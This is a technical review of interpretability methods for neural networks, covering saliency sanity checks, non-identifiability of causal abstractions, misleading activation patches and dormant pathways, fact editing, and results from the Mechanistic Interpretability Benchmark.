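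Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned whether failing a sanity check shows that a method is faulty. They observe that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct heatmap for a trained network would therefore highlight the digit, and a heatmap for a random network might do the same even if the method is sound. They treat the choice of task as a confounder, a common cause of the trained network and the test images.

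To remove it, they designed tasks with a known right answer. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network had to name the digit, and another had to identify the added shape. Both were 99% accurate. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed, and these heatmaps differed clearly from the one it produced for a random network. It therefore passed the test, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

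*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two more problems with the randomisation test. First, pure noise does extremely well on it, because two random maps have almost nothing in common. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In the paper's occlusion tests, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients, which is roughly the reverse of their ranking on the randomisation test.

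Despite these criticisms, researchers still accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and they still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the heatmaps of a new image classifier. Passing the test shows only that the scores change when the network changes. Integrated gradients would change if we randomised the weights of the two-path network, yet they are the same for that network and the one-neuron network.

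### When the narrower question is enough

Defenders of input scores can accept most of this. Sundararajan and colleagues never claimed to explain a network's logic. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the baseline, the path and the method of altering inputs. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. On this view, a score of 2 for x2 correctly describes a particular comparison with (0, 0), and the mistake is to read it as describing something else.

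That defence works for the definition of a score, but users also need to know whether the score helps with their task, which task-specific tests can show. Yona and Greenfeld suggest building artificial tasks with known answers to compare methods for one purpose at a time, instead of ruling a method out altogether. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise want researchers to define the task first. If the purpose is to find watermarks that affect a diagnosis, one can add watermarks to X-rays, train some networks that rely on them and some that do not, and count how often the scores distinguish the two. A good result would justify using the scores to look for watermarks in similar networks, regardless of theorems about all possible networks.

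Input scores can also be a first step towards finding a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of transformers, treats input attribution as separate from that research, but notes that scores help locate important inputs, which researchers can then remove to test their causal role. Knowing which words matter narrows the search for the hidden neurons that process them.

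Many users don't need to know how a network computes its output. Suppose the two-path network and the one-neuron network both assess loan applicants from their income and savings, neither of which can be negative. The networks then agree about every possible applicant. An applicant deciding whether to save more would have no use for the extra detail in an explanation that distinguished the networks, because saving more would have the same effect under either.

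The mechanism matters to the bank's engineers, because removing h2 from the first network changes the results of different applicants than removing k from the second. It would also matter if the bank began to record debts as negative savings. With an income of 1 and savings of −3, the two-path network gives −4 and the one-neuron network gives −6. Input scores computed for those values could reveal the difference, but only to someone who had already thought of testing negative values, whereas the formulas for the hidden neurons show in advance where the two networks' outputs will differ.

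## How many causal models fit the same network

Interventions on hidden neurons can distinguish networks that input-attribution scores cannot. But even if a causal model correctly predicts the results of every tested intervention, other causal models may predict them equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of its kind that fits the available evidence. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that causal explanations of neural networks are often not identifiable.

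### Two routes to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two hidden neurons, A and B. Each copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting every neuron outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. Three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both together.

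| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Preferring small circuits makes things worse here, because it rules out the circuit with both neurons, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between the other two, since A and B are interchangeable. The interventions in the last two columns identify the right circuit. They are interchange interventions, because each neuron actually has the value 1 when X is 1.

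Adding interventions can reduce the number of candidate causal models that predict every result correctly, but can't increase it. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the remaining candidates. For example, GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects includes backup name movers, which are attention heads that take over when the main name movers are disabled. A candidate that omits these backups may predict every result correctly until an intervention disables the main heads.

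In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for competing explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. Many circuits remained after they required circuits to be both faithful and minimal in size. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation either, since several algorithms matched one network and a single algorithm matched different parts of it.

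### A theorem about flexible alignments

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that lines them up with the variables of an algorithm. The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation, and any reversible recoding of the layer would do. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

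1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. Text and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
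5. The network solves the task.

The second condition can fail because a ReLU can erase a difference between inputs, and the third because some language models cannot make every word in their vocabulary the most likely one. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

The network that adds three whole numbers can illustrate the proof. Suppose that we want to show that location L1 stores x + y, whatever it really stores:

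1. We recode the activations at L1 as two new coordinates. Each of them holds a serial number that identifies the complete input, so x + y can be worked out from either one.
2. We swap the first coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). The two coordinates now hold different serial numbers. This never happens in an ordinary run, so we are still free to choose which activations the mixed pair stands for.
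3. We choose activations from which the rest of the network answers 12, as the algorithm predicts. A continuum of activations gives each answer, so every mixed pair can have its own.

To show that L1 stores x alone, we would choose activations that lead to 9 instead. The recoding is in effect a lookup table of the answers we want, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The full proof builds such a table layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information about earlier variables.

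The theorem covers all interchange interventions, including combinations of them, so testing more swaps cannot show that the algorithm is false. It does not cover interventions that set activations to values no run could produce, and it does not establish whether anyone could learn such a recoding from a limited number of examples.

### Learning the alignment in practice

Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with three kinds of alignment: whole neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network that can learn non-linear recodings. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps they had not used for training.

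They started with Geiger and colleagues' equality task, which compares the truth values of "w equals x" and "y equals z". With rotations, IIA again fell sharply in the third layer for the algorithm that computes both truth values, but with the non-linear alignment it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex alignment reached an IIA above 80%, where chance is about 50%.

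One algorithm, which stores the identity of w, stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of alignment, although the theorem suggests that a perfect alignment should exist. The network kept the information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same activations. But the activations for inputs with the same two truth values were very close together. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose truth values differed. The non-linear alignment could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%, but reached no more than 55% on the full training set, probably because it lacked the capacity for a lookup table of that size.

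This result also qualifies the earlier suggestion that the equality network discarded information about the objects after comparing them. The activations still distinguished the objects, even though they could not be found using a rotation.

Sutter and colleagues ran a more direct test on networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each represent whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm first computes "p and q" and "q and r". The other first computes q and "p or r", using the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)". They trained two networks, one to follow each algorithm, using interchange intervention training at the second layer, and then tested each network for both algorithms.

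| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA with neurons or rotations | IIA with non-linear alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | q, "p or r" | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| q, "p or r" | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| q, "p or r" | "p and q", "q and r" | About 65% | About 100% |

Half of the swaps should have changed the answer, so an alignment whose swaps had no effect would score 50%. The simple alignments identified the right algorithm both times, but the non-linear one could not distinguish between the two algorithms.

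Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear alignment reached an IIA of 100% in all four before any training, when none of them could do it. This can happen because IIA counts only runs with a swap, where the alignment can supply the answer.

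The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An alignment with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training, while the score for rotations rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. The result held in most of five separately trained versions of this model, but in one of them even a complex alignment failed. Sutter and colleagues suspect they did not train that alignment well enough.

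### Three replies

Researchers who use causal abstraction can respond by allowing only rotations or other simple alignments. This restriction rules out the lookup table, which needs a very irregular recoding, and the experiment with built-in algorithms supports the restriction. It doesn't help with the example of neurons A and B, because the rival circuits there consist of whole neurons and involve no recoding.

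Restricting the alignment to linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks can store sequences in a non-linear form, which a rotation would miss. A rotation can also contribute too much, since its IIA on the indirect-object task was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear alignments, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. They advise researchers to decide case by case, and to weigh the alignment's complexity against its accuracy when there is no reason to expect a linear code.

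A second reply is to test on new inputs, because a lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. Ordinary held-out data did not cause this failure in the Pythia experiments, where the test sentences were new but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the untrained model. The trained model still reached 100% with the non-linear alignment and a fairly high score with rotations.

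That is the best evidence that a flexible alignment can reflect something real in a trained network, but it comes from one task and one size of model. Testing on new inputs exposes an alignment that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned to do the task itself. In the equality task, the test objects were freshly drawn random vectors, yet the alignment with the random network still exceeded 80%. That alignment may have learned a general way to compare two vectors, which would also work on new ones.

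The third reply is that a network can have several true descriptions at different levels of detail. Many descriptions that seem to conflict may differ only in this way. For example, two algorithms matched the equality network, and one is the other with a variable left out. The same explanation would be hard to apply to an untrained model that matches an algorithm for a task it cannot do. And if every algorithm for a task truly describes every network that solves it, calling one true tells us nothing about the particular network. This reply therefore works only if the alignment is also limited in some way.

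### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a routine check for explanations that contain no information about the particular network. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance findings, so some of them seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

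The proposed check applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies of it with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold. A researcher can also randomise only some layers, or use a partly trained version of the network, depending on what the comparison should rule out.

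The paper demonstrates the check on probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the randomized copies, probably because the words themselves carry much of this information and it survives random processing. A probe that beats guessing therefore does not show that the network computed anything.

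The alignments with untrained Pythia models would fail the check. With the same names in training and test, the random copies score as high as the trained model, so p is close to 1. With new names, the trained model would score higher than the random copies. But the check only compares a network with random ones and doesn't compare algorithms with each other. In the experiment with built-in algorithms, the trained networks scored nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm, while random networks often scored just above 80%, so both the right and the wrong algorithm could pass.

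A researcher who keeps sampling swaps until the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) looks good will overstate it. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem because their error rate holds no matter when the researcher stops sampling. Such a test could certify that a network and an algorithm agree on at least 95% of swaps, but a rival algorithm could pass the same test.

### What a causal claim should state

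If several explanations pass the tests, researchers can at least say which claim their evidence supports. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things are associated, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next.

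One of their examples is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** if a layer's activations predict refusal, a probe can read refusal from that layer. This does not show that the layer produces the refusal.
- **Intervention:** if changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. They need not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new ways of tricking the model.
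- **Counterfactual:** if a certain change would have made the model refuse a request that it in fact answered, this holds for that one run.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for claims about a specified change to the activations, because a researcher can make the change and rerun the prompt. It is more convincing for claims about concepts. To check what the model would have done with a different sentiment but the same topic, a researcher must know which change to the activations alters only the sentiment.

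They recommend that researchers state the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. That set depends on the available tools. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, but the two can be distinguished with a magnet.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask for something similar and audit ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None of the ten had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would support the causal claim. Six discussed such assumptions in part and four did not state them. Five used a success measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. High IIA, for example, supports a causal abstraction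 only if the search found a real alignment and not an artefact of the optimisation, and the non-linear alignments violate this assumption.

The audit is weaker as a measure of the field, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and a single person classified them. It also lists no test in Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit that could have counted against the study's assumptions, but their completeness test could have.

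Two people then classified 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. But they had only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can hardly show what sections a paper contains. Their agreement on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions was also low (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a success measure as support for a causal claim, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

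Lin and Liu's remedy doesn't depend on these counts. They would have authors say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and on what basis, number their assumptions, say what result would count against each, and explain how the conclusions change if one fails. They answer the objection that this field is engineering and not causal science by saying that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They admit that these disclosures could become a formality. Disclosure would show readers which assumption had ruled out the other explanations, though it would not reduce the number that fit.

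### Comparison with input attribution

Input-attribution methods also disagree. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently in the two-path network, and no experiment on the network could show that either is wrong. The score is unique only after the user chooses a method and a baseline.

Competing causal models can pass the same test under the same definition, so choosing a definition does not remove the ambiguity. But the models describe what the hidden neurons do, so a new experiment may refute one of them, as setting B to 1 refuted the circuit with only A. Causal models have this advantage over input scores.

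*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a different remedy for each kind of ambiguity. When too many explanations fit the data because the class of explanations is too flexible, as with attribution and probes, researchers should restrict the class. When a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, a problem causal methods often face, researchers need more varied interventions. Non-linear alignments are a causal method but have the first problem, so it helps to restrict the allowed alignments rather than run more swaps.

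The best way to find the right restriction is to test alignments on networks whose algorithms are known. Researchers could try alignments of increasing complexity on many such networks, test them on new objects, compare the results with those from random networks, and see which alignments confirm the built-in algorithm and rule out its rivals. The existing experiment does this for one small task, but it favours simple alignments because training placed each variable in its own set of neurons. A fairer test would also include networks that store their variables in a known non-linear code. If some alignments recovered those variables and still ruled out the wrong algorithms, researchers would have grounds for going beyond rotations. If none did, IIA could not single out the algorithm in a network that stores its variables this way.

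## Whether interventions on hidden activations can mislead

Changing a hidden activation can put a network into a state that no input produces. The measured effect is real, but may not reflect how the network works on ordinary inputs. This is a problem for causal-graph methods because their evidence comes from changing hidden activations.

### What to put in place of an activation

To remove a component's contribution, a researcher has to replace its activation with another value, usually zero, its mean over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling). Suppose a neuron's activation a is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the output is |a − 5|. The output is then 1 for every input.

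| Replacement for a | Question it asks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the neuron were silent? | 5 |
| Mean, which is 5 | What if it kept its average level but ignored the input? | 0 |
| Value from another input, 4 or 6 | What if it responded to a different input? | 1 |

Setting the neuron to zero or to its mean shifts the output in opposite directions, which makes the neuron look important even though it never takes either value. Resampling correctly shows that switching between 4 and 6 has no effect on the output, but it can't show that the output depends on the neuron staying at one of those values. Optimal ablation sets the neuron to the constant that changes the output least, which here is 4 or 6.

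The choice of replacement value has changed conclusions in practice. Conmy and colleagues' circuit search worked on two tiny transformers when it replaced activations with zeros but not when it used values from other inputs, so zero is not always the worse choice.

The results also depend on how many activations are replaced. Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a digit classifier, choosing those whose activations varied least. He then swapped each remaining neuron's value, with a fixed probability, for its value on another image. At a probability of 0.1, the smaller network and the original agreed on 99.0% of tests, but at 0.5 they agreed on 68.9%. None of the 12 simplified networks reached 90% at the higher probability, although several did at the lower one. Swapping half the values mixes activations from two images, so some of the disagreement may come from combinations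 of activations that no single image produces.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resampling gives each component a value that it takes on some input, but those values may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons and all its natural states lie within 5 units of a centre. Measured from the centre, the states (5, 0) and (0, 5) are on the edge of this circle. Copying the first neuron's value from (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 units from the centre. If the natural states fill some other shape, enough swaps will also produce a state outside it, unless the shape is a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

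Grant and colleagues also measured this in trained networks and found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), moved activations further from their natural distribution than ordinary variation would. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong. If later layers ignore the unnatural part of an activation, it is harmless for claims about the output. They call the unnatural part pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

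Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, uses resampling to test a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis states what information each part of the network carries. The researcher replaces each part's activations with those from a random input that matches the original input on that information. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

In the network that adds three numbers, suppose the hypothesis is that location L1 carries x + y and the rest of the network supplies only z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the activation at L1 can come from a run on (0, 3, 8), where x + y is also 3, and the other activations from a run on (7, 4, 3), where z is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If L1 carries x alone and y arrives by another route, the output is 0 + 4 + 3 = 7.

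Unlike an interchange intervention, scrubbing keeps the variable's value fixed and checks that the output stays the same. It can therefore show that a hypothesis leaves something out, but not that it includes too much. If the hypothesis were that every part of the network carries the whole input, activations could be swapped only between identical inputs, so the test could never fail.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes causal scrubbing as a way to keep tests within the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately leave that distribution. Both descriptions are partly true because causal scrubbing gives each part of the network a natural value but takes these values from different inputs.

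### A direction that activates a dormant pathway

DAS searches for directions in a layer's activations, not whole neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can have the predicted effect even if the network does not normally use that direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3

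Only h3 carries the signal. Neuron h1 varies with the input but is not connected to the output. Neuron h2 is connected to the output but is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Patching from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, sets the sum h1 + h2 to 5, its value in the x = 5 run, and leaves both h3 and the difference h1 − h2 at 1. Then h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, so y = 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 instead gives the same output. The information in the first patch comes from h1, which cannot affect the output, but the patch changes the output through h2, which never varies in an ordinary run.

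The hidden activations of a transformer's MLP can change in many directions without affecting the MLP's output. In small GPT-2, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names in the indirect-object task. They searched two places around the model's eighth layer. One was the hidden layer of an MLP that, according to earlier work, contributed little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components cannot read, and patched again.

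| What they patched | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unreadable part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unreadable part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The first column shows the logit difference, and a drop above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on activity that cannot reach the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as one would expect if the model uses that direction.

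Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task. They expect to find one in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network spreads information over its neurons.

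They argue that removing the unreadable part is a bad test because it would also reject h3 in the small network. They calculate that patching what remains of the h3 direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they do not rescale the remaining direction to unit length, as patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because this network has a single output, which only one direction can affect. We therefore can't use the small network to judge the test.

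Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They also distrust the logit measure, because a fall in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 usually starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a 46.7% drop on this measure would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1. The patch clearly affects the model, though it rarely changes the answer.

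Makelov and colleagues reported a similar result for factual recall, where a patch could make a larger GPT-2 model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only implement the rule "give the other prompt's answer". There would then be no reason to expect it to work on new facts. This criticism does not apply to the indirect-object experiment, where the direction was tested on new names and sentences.

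The two groups agree about much of the evidence but disagree about what the MLP direction means. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, intervening in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and intervening in the MLP changed 4%. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, as h1 and h2 do in the two-path network, but they think it unlikely that nearly perfect cancellation occurs in every MLP where such a direction exists. Wu and colleagues argue that a network can have several correct descriptions and that its natural activity need not avoid directions that later layers ignore.

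### When later components take over

A dormant pathway can also hide an effect. Consider a network with a main component a and a backup b:

a = x, b = ReLU(x − a), y = a + b

On every input, a does all the work and b is zero. At x = 10, interventions give:

| Intervention | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Set b to 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

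Removing either component alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting a to 0 correctly shows what the network would do without a, but not what a contributes when it is present. To measure that contribution, the researcher can remove a while holding b at its ordinary value of zero. The output then falls by 10, which is the path effect of a with the backup route frozen.

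In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they removed one component of a large language model, later components that normally did little made up for part of the loss. They named this the hydra effect. The backup name movers in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit compensate in the same way. Testing one component at a time therefore understates a component's role wherever a backup exists, and a large network has too many combinations to test them all.

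### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in language models. It adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", restores one activation to its value from the run without noise, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it to choose which MLP to edit with ROME, their method for changing an MLP's output weights so that the model gives a new answer.

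Peter Hase and colleagues checked this reasoning in 2023. They measured an edit's success with a rewrite score:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.80, for example, the score is 0.78/0.98, or about 0.80. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact did not predict the layer where editing worked best. Edits could succeed in layers that seemed not to store the fact at all.

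Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is close to an intervention along a single direction of MLP activity. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Hase and colleagues' result shows that a successful edit does not prove that the fact is stored where the edit was made. It also removes a practical reason for tracing before editing. The result does not refute the tracing measurement, because restoring an activation and rewriting weights are different interventions. Using a dormant pathway is not a fault in an edit, because an edit is meant to change the model. A high rewrite score does not show whether related facts change as they should.

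### Checks on unnatural activations

Some researchers now check how far an intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Google's Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But 95% of ordinary pairs of activations at the same positions had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value above 0.99 is weak evidence that the patched activations were normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation that is unusually far from the normal distribution, and labels the patch pernicious if it also has a large effect. That rule cannot distinguish a large effect through the normal mechanism from one through a hidden pathway.

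Liu and Chen tested whether distance is a useful warning. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

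Each detector's score is how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. On a task about "he" and "she", two detectors that measure distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The interventions that succeeded through the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes.

Liu and Chen's own test checks the intervention's downstream effects by rerunning the network with every later neuron limited to the range it covers in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, which is the problem the test is designed to detect. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination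 was unusual. A version that first moves the activations towards nearby natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but 0.48 in one.

Training an alignment makes the problem worse. When DAS could use planted pathways of the easily detected kind, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" and "she" task depended mainly on them. Because these pathways were planted, the figures do not show how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was about 30% on a verb-agreement task, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

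Researchers can also penalise unnatural activations while they train the alignment. Grant and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the same accuracy. Liu and Chen object that this penalty reduces all divergence without targeting the harmful part. In their GPT-2 tests, nearly all DAS successes depended on planted pathways. Their own penalty, on unnatural activity in later layers, cut that share to under 5%. When they barred DAS from the real signal, however, the penalty did not remove the false successes.

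### The same difficulty with inputs

Input attribution can also put a network into unnatural states, since partly covered photographs and the dimmed images that integrated gradients uses may resemble nothing in the training data. Unnatural states are therefore no reason to prefer input scores to causal graphs. Input methods do have the practical advantage that a person can see that an altered photograph is strange, which is hard to see in an altered activation because it is a list of numbers.

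A search through ordinary text could settle much of the dispute over hidden activations. Makelov and colleagues define a direction as dormant relative to a particular set of inputs, so a pathway that is inactive on indirect-object prompts may be active elsewhere. Researchers could look for passages that put the later layers into the state that a patch creates, then check whether that state has the same effect there. If they found such passages for the MLP direction in GPT-2, the patch would have revealed a mechanism that the model uses, though not for this task. If a thorough search found none, it would be hard to defend the claim that the model normally uses the direction. Running the same search on the suspicious Qwen results would show whether hidden pathways are a problem in unmodified models.

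## What direct comparisons have found

A shared test can show which of two methods does a job better, even when their supporters disagree about theory. Most recent shared tests compare methods for finding the important parts inside a language model. Attribution methods have done well in these tests, but they were used to score internal parts, so the results are only weak evidence about how useful it is to score inputs.

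### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method in their own way, which made results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance for a task. In the causal-variable track, a method has to find where the model stores a given variable of a proposed algorithm.

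The benchmark uses four open models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The main tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, and answering two kinds of questions: multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and school science questions. Each example comes with fixed counterfactual prompts that supply the replacement activations. The public leaderboards use a private test set.

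To score a circuit C, the researchers keep its activations and replace all others with those from the counterfactual prompt. They then measure m, the logit difference between the original prompt's correct answer and the counterfactual's. Faithfulness compares C with the full network N and the empty circuit ∅:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

In the two-path network, y = h1 − h2 can stand in for the logit difference. At the input (3, 1), h1 is 4, h2 is 2 and y is 2. At the counterfactual input (0, 0), all three are zero. A circuit with both neurons has f = 1. A circuit with only h1 leaves out h2, which lowers y, so it outputs 4 and has f = 2.

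Whether a faithfulness of 2 is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. With k as the share of the network that the circuit keeps, they are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit captures the parts that help the model answer correctly, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, including the effect of any parts that hurt the model's performance, so zero is best.

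### Which methods found the best circuits

The table shows CMD for three of the eleven combinations of model and task. Its last column comes from a separate test on a network with a known circuit.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
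| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients, inputs varied | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| The same with integrated gradients, activations varied | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

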